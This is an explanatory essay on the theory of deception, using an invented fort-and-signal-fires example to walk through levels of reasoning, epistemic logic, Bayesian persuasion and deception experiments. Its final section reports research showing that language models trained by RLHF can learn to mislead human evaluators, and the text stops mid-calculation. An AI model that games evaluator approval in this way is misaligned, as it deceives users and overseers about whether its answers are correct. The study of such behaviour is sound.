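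Children may tell some of their first lies without reasoning about what others believe. Top and colleagues cite experiments in which children who lie better also do better on tests of theory of mind. Yet spontaneous lying appears between the ages of two and three, and most children don't pass standard false-belief tests until about four. A two-year-old who denies taking a biscuit may have learned only that "no" gets a better reaction than "yes".

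Lying in the full adult sense may require more than level 1. In Paul Grice's account of communication, a speaker wants the hearer to recognise what the speaker is trying to convey. A liar would so have to think about what the hearer thinks the liar wants, which Ana never needs to do with her fires.

### Up the levels and round again

At level 0, Bo trusts the fires. Ana, at level 1, knows this and lights extra ones when her fort is weak.

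At level 2, Bo knows what a level-1 Ana does. A strong fort shows many fires, but now so does a weak one, so seeing many fires tells him nothing. By Bayes' rule his credence that the fort is strong is

0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3,

which is where it started, so he attacks.

At level 3, Ana knows that Bo will attack no matter how many fires he sees. Extra fires would leave her with −1 instead of 0, so she saves the wood. But if weak forts stop lighting extra fires, only strong forts show many, and the fires are informative again. Bo works this out at level 4 and trusts the fires again, so at level 5 Ana goes back to lighting extra ones.

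The table gives Bo's average gain over many nights, and Ana's payoff on a night when her fort is weak.

| | Ana saves the wood (level 3) | Ana lights extra fires (levels 1 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bo trusts the fires (levels 0 and 4) | Bo 0.7, Ana 0 | Bo 0, Ana 9 |
| Bo ignores the fires (level 2) | Bo 0.4, Ana 0 | Bo 0.4, Ana −1 |

In every box of the payoff table, one agent would do better by changing its choice. Further reasoning about each other doesn't lead them to a stable outcome, because the pattern of choices repeats every four levels. The only equilibrium is for both to randomise in the right proportions.

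So an agent that reasons more deeply isn't always safer from deception. Bo at level 4 has thought about the fires much longer than Ana has at level 1, but she fools him as easily as if he had never thought about them, because he expected a subtler opponent. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) lists four necessary conditions for a deceptive policy. The policy must be at least as good for the deceiver as any alternative, make the target find a false account of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one, and leave the target worse off. The deceiver must also reason more deeply than the target. Ana at level 1 meets the first three conditions against Bo at level 4 but not the fourth, and it would be odd to conclude that she hasn't deceived him.

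Suspicion can also hurt Bo. If he reasons at level 2 but faces a commander who would never light a fire for show, he ignores fires that really do indicate a strong fort, and attacks strong forts along with weak ones.

Top and colleagues report that when Zhang and others fitted computer models to people's answers in a logic puzzle, most participants came out as only first-order reasoners. They also describe Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which says that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious, so Bo at level 0 is not unusually gullible. Their own logic requires an upper limit on depth, and they suggest that 42 should be enough for any human interaction.

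### What a lie does to the target's beliefs

Suppose Ana gives up on fires and sends Bo a message that her fort is strong. Logicians would describe the situation with two possible worlds, one in which the fort is strong and one in which it is weak. From each world, arrows lead to the worlds that an agent considers possible there, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of them. The real world is the weak one. Ana's arrow from it leads straight back to it, so she believes that the fort is weak. Bo's arrows lead to both worlds, so he has no firm belief either way. (His 0.3 has no place in this picture, which deals only in what an agent does or doesn't rule out.)

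Dynamic epistemic logic adds events that change the arrows. Events have arrows of their own, because people can be wrong about what has just happened. This example has two events. In one, Ana sincerely says that the fort is strong, which can happen only where she believes it. In the other, she says so as a lie, which can happen only where she believes the opposite. The model represents the deception by having Bo's arrow lead from the lie to the sincere statement, while Ana's arrow leads from the lie back to itself.

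We find the new beliefs by pairing each world with each event. Bo considers a pair possible if he considered its world possible before, its event is what he thinks happened, and that event could have happened in that world. He thinks Ana spoke sincerely. She couldn't have done so in the weak world, because in that world she doesn't believe the fort is strong. The only pair left is a strong fort with a sincere Ana. Bo now believes that the fort is strong and that Ana believes it is. Ana still believes the fort is weak, and she believes she has fooled him.

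The definition of lying by Sakama and colleagues, given earlier, specifies what counts as a lie but cannot represent this change of belief. The change can also go badly wrong. If Bo had already been certain that the fort was weak, no pair would be left and his arrows would lead nowhere. He would then believe everything, because he believes whatever is true in all the worlds his arrows lead to, and there would be no such world in which a statement could be false. Top and colleagues describe how Hans van Ditmarsch dealt with this by distinguishing three kinds of listener. A credulous listener believes any lie, a sceptical one rejects a lie that conflicts with what they already believe, and a third kind ranks worlds by plausibility and revises their beliefs accordingly.

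### A lie over the target's head

These logics assume that every agent can reason to any depth. Top and colleagues drop that assumption by giving every arrow a level. After following one agent's arrow, you can follow another agent's arrow only if its level is lower. A level-0 agent therefore can't take another agent's perspective, because no other agent has any arrows in the worlds it considers possible.

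In their example, an agent who reasons at level 1 knows that something is true, while a second agent, who reasons at level 0, doesn't know whether it is. The first lies by saying that she doesn't believe it. In the case of the fort, Ana knows that it is weak and tells Bo, "I don't believe that my fort is weak."

Most listeners would learn something from that statement, but it is about Ana's beliefs, which a level-0 Bo can't represent. The model has him treat it as true whatever the facts are, so he still considers both worlds possible and learns nothing about the fort. For the same reason, Ana can't deceive him by falsely claiming to believe that the fort is not weak.

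This protection is narrow. If Ana had said "my fort is strong", Bo could have understood the statement without thinking about her, and under the same rules he would have believed it. The protection also depends on how the modeller treats statements that are too deep for the listener. Top and colleagues mention an alternative in which the listener drops the part about beliefs and keeps the rest, so "I believe that my fort is strong" becomes "my fort is strong" and Bo is fooled. That seems closer to how people listen. Children who fail at second-order reasoning tend to fall back on first-order reasoning instead of answering at random, which gives this alternative some support.

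Under either rule, a level-0 Bo can't suspect Ana of lying, because he would have to think that she believes one thing and says another. In the logic, he counts as believing that she believes contradictions, because she has no arrows in his worlds. Top and colleagues interpret this to mean that, to Bo, Ana has no mind.

### Three wise men, two of them liars

A target who can represent other people's beliefs may still take their honesty for granted. In a classic puzzle, a king paints a white dot on the forehead of each of three wise men. He tells them that at least one dot is white, and asks each in turn for the colour of his own. The first says he doesn't know, and the second, having heard him, says the same. The third takes them at their word and answers "white". He reasons that if his dot were black, the second man would have known that his own was white, since otherwise the first would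 have seen two black dots and known his own colour.

Rose (1985) adds a sequel in *Toward a Unified Model of Deception*. The king replaces the first two men with liars and repaints the dots white, black and white. He warns the third man about the other two, but the third man ignores the warning because nobody has ever lied to the king. The first man says "white" and the second says "black". The third man reasons that if his own dot were white, the first man couldn't have known his colour. The first man seemed to know, so the third man concludes that the first man saw two black dots. He wrongly says "black", and the king banishes him.

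His reasoning is fine if the others are honest, and the second man's answer seems to confirm it. The better-known muddy children puzzle, in which children work out from one another's answers whether their own foreheads are dirty, also depends on honesty. Torres (2021), in *An Agent Framework for Manipulation Games*, points out that the puzzle can't proceed if there is a liar among the children.

Rose's third man could have answered correctly by acting on the warning. In Rose's solution, he knows that the first man may or may not lie, and that the second always lies but believes everyone else is truthful. Suppose the first man told the truth, so that the third man's dot is black. The second man would then have concluded that his own dot was black and, being a liar, would not have said "black". But he did. So the first man lied, and the third man's dot is white.

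This works only because the third man knows how the two liars behave. If the second man sometimes told the truth, or didn't trust the first, his answer would prove nothing. The second man also reasons poorly. He can see the third man's white dot, so he should have realised that the first man couldn't know his own colour. He means his answer as a lie, but it is true, because his dot is black and he doesn't know it.

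### Pretending to be random

*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated players to study what happens when a target expects too much cunning. The players play 12 rounds of an ultimatum game. In each round, the sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. Refusing a poor offer costs the receiver that share but may bring better offers later.

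| Depth | Player | How it plays |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Random sender | Makes offers at random and ignores the replies |
| −1 | Threshold sender | Starts by offering about nothing, offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance |
| 0 | Receiver | Works out which of these two senders it faces |
| 1 | Sender | Predicts what a depth-0 receiver will conclude |
| 2 | Receiver | Expects a depth-1 sender or a random one |

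The depths match the levels in the fort example. Bo is at 0 or 2, Ana is at 1, and a commander who lights only the ordinary fires would be at −1.

A depth-0 receiver can usually infer the sender's type from the first offer. An offer of nothing suggests a threshold sender, so the receiver keeps refusing until the offers improve. A higher offer suggests a random sender, which refusals can't influence, so the receiver accepts any offer that meets its minimum.

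The depth-1 sender takes advantage of this. Its first offer is between 0.1 and 0.4, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make, so the receiver decides that the sender is random. The sender then drops to the lowest offer it can get away with and stays there. A random sender is exactly as likely to produce that sequence of offers as any other, so the receiver doesn't change its mind. With its generous first offer, the sender gives up a little to create a false belief, as Ana did with her extra fires.

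A depth-2 receiver sees through this and deceives in turn. If its real minimum is 0, it refuses low offers as if its minimum were 0.35, which pushes the greedier of the two depth-1 senders to offer more. The sender still earns more than the receiver because the game favours it, but the gap is smaller.

The depth-2 receiver does worse when its opponent isn't clever. Against a sender that really is random, it suspects a trick and needs 5 rounds on average to accept the truth, while the depth-0 receiver needs 2. It loses considerably more against a threshold sender. It expects a scheming sender to open high, so when the threshold sender opens by offering nothing, it concludes that the sender must be random. It therefore accepts most of the low offers. The threshold sender would improve them only after a refusal, so the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct it.

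Alon and colleagues connect this with paranoia. Suppose you wave to a friend in the street and get no wave back. Your friend may not have seen you, may have seen you and chosen to ignore you, or may have followed you there to upset you by pretending not to see you. The first explanation is usually right, and each later one requires your friend to have given you more thought.

The comparison to paranoia fits only part of the results. The receiver that suspects a random sender of scheming looks a little paranoid, but it recovers after a few rounds. The more damaging mistake is closer to resignation, because the receiver concludes that its actions will make no difference. Both mistakes are also partly due to the design. A depth-2 receiver's model leaves out threshold senders, although the receiver would know how to respond to one if it recognised it.

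In further runs, the players chose much more erratically, and the depth-2 receiver mistook a random sender for a well-meaning depth-1 sender playing clumsily. Alon and colleagues conclude that suspicion requires both ambiguous behaviour and an observer who reads the ambiguity as intended. They propose experiments with people to test this, but their evidence comes from simulations.

### Noticing that something is wrong

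Suppose that Bo, still at level 0, marches past five forts in Ana's province and sees many fires at every one. Only 30 per cent of forts are strong, so if the fires reflected each fort's true strength, he would see this with probability 0.3⁵, or about one time in 400. He can't explain it, since he has never considered that fires might be lit for show, but he can tell that something is wrong. If he then ignores the fires and relies on the 30 per cent figure, he will attack, as he would at level 2, but without doing the level-2 reasoning.

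The later paper by Alon and colleagues gives the depth-0 receiver an alarm of this kind, called the ℵ-mechanism after the Hebrew letter aleph. In their version of the game, offers range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so a truly random sender would make eleven offers in a row of 0.1 or less about once in 140 million games. Without the alarm, the receiver still treats such a sender as random, because it only compares the types of sender it knows about and none of the others fits better.

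The alarm checks whether any of the sender types the receiver knows fits well enough. For each type, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers, compresses them with gzip, a common file-compression program, and compares the results with a compressed version of the offers it has actually received. Repetitive sequences compress unusually well, so this check exposes a supposedly random sender that keeps making the same offer. The receiver also compares its total earnings with what it should have earned from each type by now. If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no type is left, the receiver refuses every offer, and neither player earns any more.

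The sender knows about the alarm and can predict what will set it off, so the threat of triggering it is enough to change how the sender plays. Without the alarm, the depth-1 sender kept between 40 and 70 per cent more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's threshold. With the alarm, the sender still pretended to be random but had to vary its offers and pay more. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

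A fairer split doesn't always leave the receiver with more. Against the less greedy sender, the best settings doubled the receiver's average from 0.1 a round to 0.2, while others cut it by more than half. Against the greedier sender, the alarm usually went off early, and the receiver ended up with less than 0.1 in all but the most lenient setting. The sender also lost heavily, which may deter it.

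The alarm also goes off at innocent senders. When the sender really was random, the chance of at least one false alarm during the game was below one half in the most lenient setting and close to 1 in strict ones. Even lenient settings reduced the receiver's average from an expected 0.5 to about 0.4. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism overly aggressive, and the arithmetic supports this. In the setting that narrowed the gap by 40 per cent, the earnings check accepts only the middle 40 per cent of simulated totals, so roughly 60 per cent of honest random senders would fail it on any one occasion. The receiver repeats the check every round and gives no second chances.

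The mechanism does better in a second game, where a player loses nothing by playing safe. One player picks a row and the other a column, and the column player pays the row player the amount shown. The set of payments is chosen at random. The row player may know which set applies, but the column player has to guess from the row player's moves.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
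| Set 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Set 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Set 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose set 1 applies. A simple row player who knows this picks the top row, which has an average payoff of 2, compared with 2/3 for the bottom row. A depth-0 column player sees this choice, infers set 1 and picks the middle column, which loses nothing. A depth-1 row player starts with the bottom row instead. The depth-0 column player then infers set 2, picks the left column and loses 4. A depth-2 column player recognises the bluff and picks the right column, which wins 2 a round for as long as the row player keeps choosing the bottom row.

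When the depth-1 row player has the alarm, it notices that no depth-0 opponent would keep choosing the right-hand column. It then switches to the row whose worst result is least bad, which is the top row, the same one an honest player would choose. The column player moves to the middle column, and neither player loses anything. In this case the alarm protects a deceiver from a better deceiver by leading to honest play.

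In both games, the alarm cannot distinguish deceit from a mistake in the agent's own model of the other player. It can even go off when a sender is more generous than expected. It does not reveal the deceiver's goal, and a deceiver who knows the limits that trigger it can stay just inside them. Detection also requires a series of observations, but Ana only has to fool Bo once, and a fort with many fires is not unusual on a single night.

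## Deceiving an agent that expects deception

Bo marched past five forts before he noticed that something was wrong, and even then he couldn't say what. Suppose instead that a deserter tells him exactly how often weak forts light extra fires. Bo still can't see the garrison, but he can count the fires and update his credence correctly by Bayes' rule. He might still be deceived, even though he now allows for the extra fires.

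### What Bayes' rule prevents

Let x be the probability that Ana lights extra fires when her fort is weak. Strong forts always show many fires, so Bo sees many on 0.3 + 0.7x of all nights. His credence that the fort is strong is then

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

When he sees few fires, his credence is 0. His average credence is the sum of these values, each multiplied by how often he reaches it. The 0.3 + 0.7x cancels, so for any x the average equals his prior, the credence of 0.3 he had before he looked.

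The same holds for any kind of signal. If Bo knows the strategy, his credence after a signal is the share of nights with that signal on which the fort is strong. Adding up the strong nights over all the signals counts each one once, so his average credence over all nights is still 30 per cent.

The Bo who trusted the fires breaks this rule. Every night he sees many fires and is certain that the fort is strong, so his average credence is 1. He can be wrong on average only because he is wrong about what Ana does.

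But Ana can still mislead the informed Bo on a single night. If x is 3/7, seeing many fires raises his credence that the fort is strong from 0.3 to 0.5, and the fort is weak on half of those nights. On the other weak nights, he sees few fires and his credence falls to 0. His credence across all weak nights averages about 0.21, so even when the fort is weak, the fires bring him closer to the truth on average.

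Bayes' rule also limits how often Ana can keep Bo away. He stays away only if his credence is at least 0.5 (assuming he stays away when indifferent). If he stayed away on more than 60 per cent of nights, his average credence would be above the 0.3 that Bayes' rule requires. So no system of fires, drums or letters can keep an informed Bo away on more than 60 per cent of nights.

### Committing to a bluff

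If Ana is always honest, Bo stays away on the 30 per cent of nights when the fort is strong. She can double this to 60 per cent if she can commit in advance. Suppose she gives control of the woodpile to a clerk. On each weak night the clerk draws one of seven tokens, three of them red, and lights extra fires only if the token is red. Bo knows about the clerk and trusts him to follow the rule.

Many fires now appear on 60 per cent of nights (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7). Bo's credence when he sees them is 0.5, so he stays away every time. Ana's average payoff rises from 3 to 5.7, even after paying for the wood. With a fourth red token, Bo's credence would drop below 0.5 and he would attack every night.

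*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. He chooses what to investigate, but he must by law report the full result. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

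It works because some bad news does the sender no harm. Bo would attack if he had no fires to go by, so Ana is no worse off on nights when his credence falls from 0.3 to 0. Those nights allow his credence to rise to 0.5 on others, which changes what he does. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule requires only that the credences average to the prior, and that any set of credences that does so can be produced by some signal.

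The clerk matters more than the tokens, because on a weak night when he draws a white token, Ana would want to overrule him. Extra fires would gain her 10 and lose her 1. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or conceal the result once it is known. That may sometimes be true of prosecutors, but it usually isn't true of commanders of forts.

### Without the clerk

Now Ana decides for herself each night. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, because of the cycle of levels described in the previous section, so both randomise in equilibrium.

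Ana is willing to randomise only if lighting the fires and saving the wood are worth the same to her. Saving the wood is worth 0, because Bo attacks when he sees few fires. If s is the probability that he stays away when he sees many fires, lighting them is worth 10s − 1. So s must be 0.1, and he must attack with probability 0.9 when he sees many fires. Bo is willing to randomise only if his credence is exactly 0.5, so Ana must light extra fires on 3/7 of weak nights, as the clerk did.

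So Bo learns as much from the fires as before, but he stays away on only 6 per cent of nights (0.6 × 0.1).

If false fires are free, even this disappears. If there were any chance that many fires would keep Bo away, a weak Ana would always light them. His credence would then be 0.3 and he would attack. So in equilibrium he attacks every night. Ana might still save her wood on some weak nights, since Bo attacks either way, and few fires would then reveal that the fort was weak. The fires therefore carry no information only if she always lights them, but they never carry information that changes what Bo does.

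| | Weak fort lights extra fires | Bo's credence on seeing many | Bo stays away | Bo's average payoff | Ana's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fires | Never | 1 | 30% of nights | 0.7 | 3 |
| Ana can commit | 3/7 of the time | 0.5 | 60% | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Ana can't commit | 3/7 of the time | 0.5 | 6% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| False fires are free | 3/7 of the time or more | 0.3 to 0.5 | Never | 0.4 | 0 |

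Bo gets 0.4 in the last three rows, the same as if he ignored the fires. Without the clerk, Ana does much worse than she would if she were unable to bluff. When her fort is weak, she gains nothing on average from bluffing. When it is strong, Bo attacks it nine times in ten, although honest fires would have kept him away. He attacks strong forts on 27 per cent of all nights, while a bluff keeps him from a weak one on only 3 per cent. So most of the damage comes from Bo's suspicion, and very little from the bluffs themselves.

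More expensive wood would help her. If extra fires cost 2, then to keep her indifferent, Bo would have to stay away with probability 0.2 when a fort has many fires, and her average payoff would double to 0.6.

Few generals decide at random whether to attack, but Ana would face the same odds if one commander in ten always trusted the fires and the rest always attacked. If more than one in ten trusted them, she would light extra fires on every weak night.

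The economist Vincent Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, describes a similar puzzle about messages that are free to send. When the sender's and receiver's interests are opposed, the receiver can only use an informative message in ways that hurt the sender. The sender therefore does better to make the message uninformative, and the receiver ignores it. Yet such messages do deceive people. In 1944 the Allies set up a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans put too much of their defence at Calais while the real army landed in Normandy. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick, takes that road and is ambushed.

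In an earlier model, Crawford explains such cases by supposing that some receivers take messages literally and others always assume the opposite. A cleverer sender can exploit whichever kind is more common.

### Lies, deception and damage

Whether anyone can deceive the informed Bo depends partly on what counts as deception in a game. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Joel Sobel (2019) defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning the sender knows is false, such as "the fort is strong" when the sender knows it isn't. The definition doesn't mention the listener. Fires have no accepted meaning, so lighting them isn't lying by this definition either.

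Deception, in contrast, depends on what the receiver will believe. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Formally, let μ(· | m) be the receiver's credences after message m. The message is deceptive when the true state is θ if there is another message n, after which the receiver gives θ some credence, such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ,

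where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of credences that gives the truth no weight. The beliefs after m are thus the beliefs after n, diluted with something false.

On a night when the fort is weak and the clerk is in charge, few fires would make Bo certain that the fort is weak. Many fires leave him giving that a probability of 0.5, an equal mixture of that certainty and the false certainty that the fort is strong. The extra fires are therefore deceptive, even though he knows about the tokens.

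With more than two possible states, a message can dilute beliefs in odder ways. Suppose the fort is weak, but for all Bo knows it could be strong or abandoned. One message leaves him with credences of 0.6 for weak and 0.4 for strong. Another leaves him with 0.3 for weak, 0.2 for strong and 0.5 for abandoned. The second is deceptive because its credences are an equal mix of the first message's credences and the false certainty that the fort is abandoned. Sobel would call it strongly deceptive only if the first message's credences lay on a straight line between the second's and the truth. They don't, because the first message also leaves Bo surer that the fort is strong. If an abandoned fort is as safe to attack as a weak one, the second message may lead him to the better choice.

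Sobel distinguishes harm from deception. A message is damaging if another available message would have given the receiver a better result. The clerk's false fires are damaging, since few fires would have led Bo to attack and gain 1. A bluff is a deceptive message that the sender wouldn't have chosen if the receiver had known the truth. The false fires are also bluffs, because Ana wouldn't waste wood on them if Bo knew that her fort was weak.

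Sobel's definition works less well when false fires are free and Ana always lights them. Bo's credence stays at 0.3 and he attacks, as he should. But if he had seen only a few fires, he would have known that the fort was weak, so by this definition she deceives him every weak night, even though she never changes his mind or his plans. Her fires do no damage and aren't bluffs. This seems to stretch the word "deceive", and "withhold" would fit better.

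Letters are different because either kind of fort can send any letter. If every commander writes "my fort is strong" and Bo ignores all letters, Ana lies when her fort is weak but doesn't deceive him. Sobel regards it as essential that a receiver who ignores a message can't be deceived by it. He therefore prefers to compare a message with the sender's other options rather than with the receiver's prior beliefs, because the second comparison could count a receiver as deceived by a message that had no effect on him.

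### Whether Bo can complain

So Sobel would say that Ana deceives the informed Bo on some nights. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whose view Sobel discusses, would say that she never does. They treat deception as creating false beliefs and exploiting them, and count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior and the strategies actually in use. Bo's credence of 0.5 doesn't conflict with either, because exactly half the forts that show many fires are strong, as Ana told him.

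The field's name reflects this view. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and says the people being persuaded understand how that information arises.

Ana's answer defends her whole policy better than it defends what happens on a particular night. A poker player may know exactly how often an opponent bluffs and still lose a hand to a bluff. It would be strange to say that knowing the frequency means the player wasn't bluffed. Sobel says that a rational receiver is not deceived "on average", although he knows that the sender will sometimes deceive him.

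The traditional definition gives a third answer. It requires a false belief, and at 0.5 Bo doesn't believe that the fort is strong. He has merely failed to learn that it is weak. The false fires then resemble the hay in front of the gate, which was concealment. (The behavioural test from the causal games would still count him as believing that the fort is strong, because he acts as if he knew it.)

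But this depends on the stakes, not on his knowing the strategy. Suppose capturing a weak fort is worth 9 to Bo instead of 1. He now attacks unless his credence that the fort is strong is at least 0.9, so Ana can light false fires on only 1 weak night in 21 if they are to deter him. When Bo sees many fires, he is right to be 90 per cent sure that the fort is strong, and most people would say that he believes it. One time in ten the fort is weak, and Ana, who knows this, lit the fires to make him believe it is strong. That meets every condition of the traditional definition, at least if 90 per cent is enough for belief.

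So an agent who knows the deceiver's strategy and reasons perfectly can still be deceived, though only as often as the odds allow.

### Knowing only the average

That limit disappears if what Bo knows about Ana's behavior is true but too general. Ettinger and Jehiel (2005) build their account of deception on this idea in *Towards a Theory of Deception*. They think a fully rational target can't be deceived, because it understands its opponent's strategy perfectly. The target in their account knows only how its opponent behaves on average across a group of situations, and assumes the opponent behaves that way in each one.

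They illustrate it with the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven young kids. The mother goat tells her kids that they will know the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. They turn him away twice, and each time he learns which sign gave him away. He comes back with a soft voice and floured paws, and they open the door. The signs were generally reliable, but the kids were wrong to keep trusting them once the wolf knew what they were.

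The same can happen to Bo. Suppose that an enemy army is near on one night in ten. Weak forts light extra fires on those nights and save their wood on the others. Bo has heard from travellers, correctly, that weak forts show many fires 10 per cent of the time, but nobody has told him which nights those are. When he sees many fires, he calculates

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81,

and goes home. For a traveller who passes on a random night, 0.81 would be exactly right. But Bo only ever comes with an army, and on those nights every fort shows many fires, so his credence should stay at 0.3.

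Bo now stays away from every fort and gets 0, which is worse than the 0.4 he would get by deciding without looking. His average credence outside a fort is 0.81, far above his prior, so Ana has misled him on average. She couldn't do this if he knew her strategy.

More travellers' reports wouldn't help him, because the 10 per cent figure is already correct. Ana has no reason to change what she does either, since extra fires help her when an army is near and waste wood when none is. The situation is therefore an equilibrium in Ettinger and Jehiel's sense, where each agent does what is best given its beliefs, and the averages it relies on are accurate.

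The trick works because enemies are rarely near. Bo's credence stays at 0.5 or more as long as an enemy is near on at most 3/7 of nights. If enemies come more often, weak forts can't light extra fires every time. If an enemy comes every night, there is only one kind of situation to average over, so the result is the ordinary equilibrium.

Ettinger and Jehiel connect this with what social psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character and overlook their situation. Bo treats showing many fires as a trait of strong forts, and forgets that his own army is part of the reason for the fires.

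He could escape the deception by keeping a separate record of the forts he has visited himself, and the theory doesn't explain why he wouldn't. In *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, Jehiel (2026) lists possible next steps for the theory, including explaining how people come to group situations as they do. Until someone explains this, the theory can show how a given grouping makes deception possible, but not which agents will have that grouping.

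### A concession that invites another

Ettinger and Jehiel also apply the idea to bargaining. In one of their examples, recast here for Ana and Bo, the two are at peace and have to divide 400 coins. Ana moves first. At each turn, a player either gives the other 100 coins or calls a mediator, who splits the remaining coins equally. The player who calls the mediator pays a fee of 7 per cent of those remaining coins.

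| How it ends | Ana gets | Bo gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ana calls the mediator at once | 172 | 200 |
| Ana gives 100, then Bo calls | 150 | 229 |
| Each gives 100, then Ana calls | 186 | 200 |
| Ana gives 100 a second time, then Bo calls | 150 | 243 |
| Each gives 100 twice | 200 | 200 |

If both are fully rational and know it, Ana calls the mediator at once. Bo would call at the last turn, because 243 is more than 200. So Ana would call at the turn before, Bo at the turn before that, and so on back to the start.

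Now suppose that a third of negotiators are trusting and the rest are shrewd. Bo can't tell which kind Ana is. He knows that trusting negotiators always make concessions and that shrewd ones make them half the time, but he doesn't know that shrewd ones always make the first concession and never the second.

Ana is shrewd and gives him 100 coins. Bo reasons that a trusting negotiator would certainly have done this and a shrewd one would have done it half the time, so his credence that she is trusting rises from 1/3 to

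(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2.

He concludes that she will make another concession with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Giving her 100 coins then seems to be worth 3/4 × 243 + 1/4 × 200, or about 232, slightly more than the 229 he would get by calling the mediator. So he gives her the coins. Ana calls the mediator and ends up with 186 instead of 172.

Both kinds of negotiator make the first concession, so Bo should have learned nothing from it. The true chance of a second was still 1/3, so his own concession was worth only about 214. The trusting negotiators also make a mistake, because they know that their opponents concede three quarters of the time overall but don't realise that those opponents never make the last concession.

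The example also has an equilibrium in which everyone calls the mediator whenever they can, so the theory shows only that this deception is possible. The published version, *A Theory of Deception* (2010), also applies the theory to a bargaining problem.

### What people do in the laboratory

German counter-intelligence tried something like Ana's first concession during the Second World War. It captured radio transmitters from a Soviet spy network and used them to keep sending Moscow accurate and important information, presumably to build trust for a lie at a key moment, but the network's leader managed to warn Moscow.

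Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) turned this into a game in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*. In each of 20 rounds, a sender sees whether a number is 0 or 1 and sends a message about it. The receiver picks a value between 0 and 1, earns more the closer it is to the number, and then learns whether the message was true. The fifth round counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five is a machine that always tells the truth. The others are people who earn more the further the receiver's value is from the number.

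The obvious trick is to tell the truth for four rounds and lie in the fifth. About 27 per cent of human senders did this, compared with about 15 per cent if everyone were fully rational. It also earned more than senders' other strategies, whereas in equilibrium every strategy in use should earn the same. Receivers placed too much trust in senders whose first four messages were true.

The experimenters had told receivers that human senders lied about half the time overall. A receiver who applies that rate to every round expects only one human in 16 to send four true messages in a row. After four such messages, the receiver's credence that the sender is human falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so they put the probability of a lie in the fifth round at 0.1.

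Ettinger and Jehiel found that the results fit best if three quarters of people reason in this coarse way. In their model, coarse senders lie at random and the other quarter use the trick deliberately. One in 32 of the random liars produces the same pattern by chance, so about 27 per cent of all senders produce it (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/32). A receiver who knew this would put the probability of a lie in the fifth round at 0.5, five times the coarse receiver's estimate.

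That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose the three quarters to fit the data. Better evidence comes from changes to the game. If players were fully rational, halving the number of machines should cut the share of senders who use the trick to about 7.5 per cent, and doubling the weight of the fifth round should raise it to about 18 per cent. The coarse model predicts no change in either case, and the share stayed roughly the same in both. The published version, *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), puts the share at roughly 25 per cent across several variants and reports that most receivers showed no caution in the key round if they had not yet caught the sender lying.

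The design may have encouraged coarse reasoning, though, because it gave receivers an overall rate of lying, the kind of average they rely on according to the theory. Even when senders could lie as often as they liked, receivers heard the overall rate from earlier games. Telling receivers what human senders earned made little difference in the first two games, but behaviour changed somewhat with more practice.

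Neither theory explains why only 5 per cent of senders used the trick when the game ended straight after the fifth round. Full rationality predicts the same share as in the long game, and the coarse model predicts almost the same share. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that when the important round is also the last, people may be less likely to expect others to reason naively.

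## Whether AI systems aim at beliefs or at outcomes

Ettinger and Jehiel in effect paid the senders in their experiments to mislead. Chatbot developers don't want to reward chatbots for misleading people, but a common training method rewards a chatbot according to what someone believes about its work.

### Rewarding what the evaluator believes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a new answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what the reward model predicts. These can differ, and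 although developers want correct answers, the training uses only the reward model's prediction.

An evaluator who can check everything about an answer will approve it only if it is correct. An evaluator who can't check everything has to rely on indirect evidence, as Bo does when counting fires because the garrison is out of sight.

Suppose a share c of the model's answers are correct, and evaluators approve correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The overall approval rate is

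ca + (1 − c)b.

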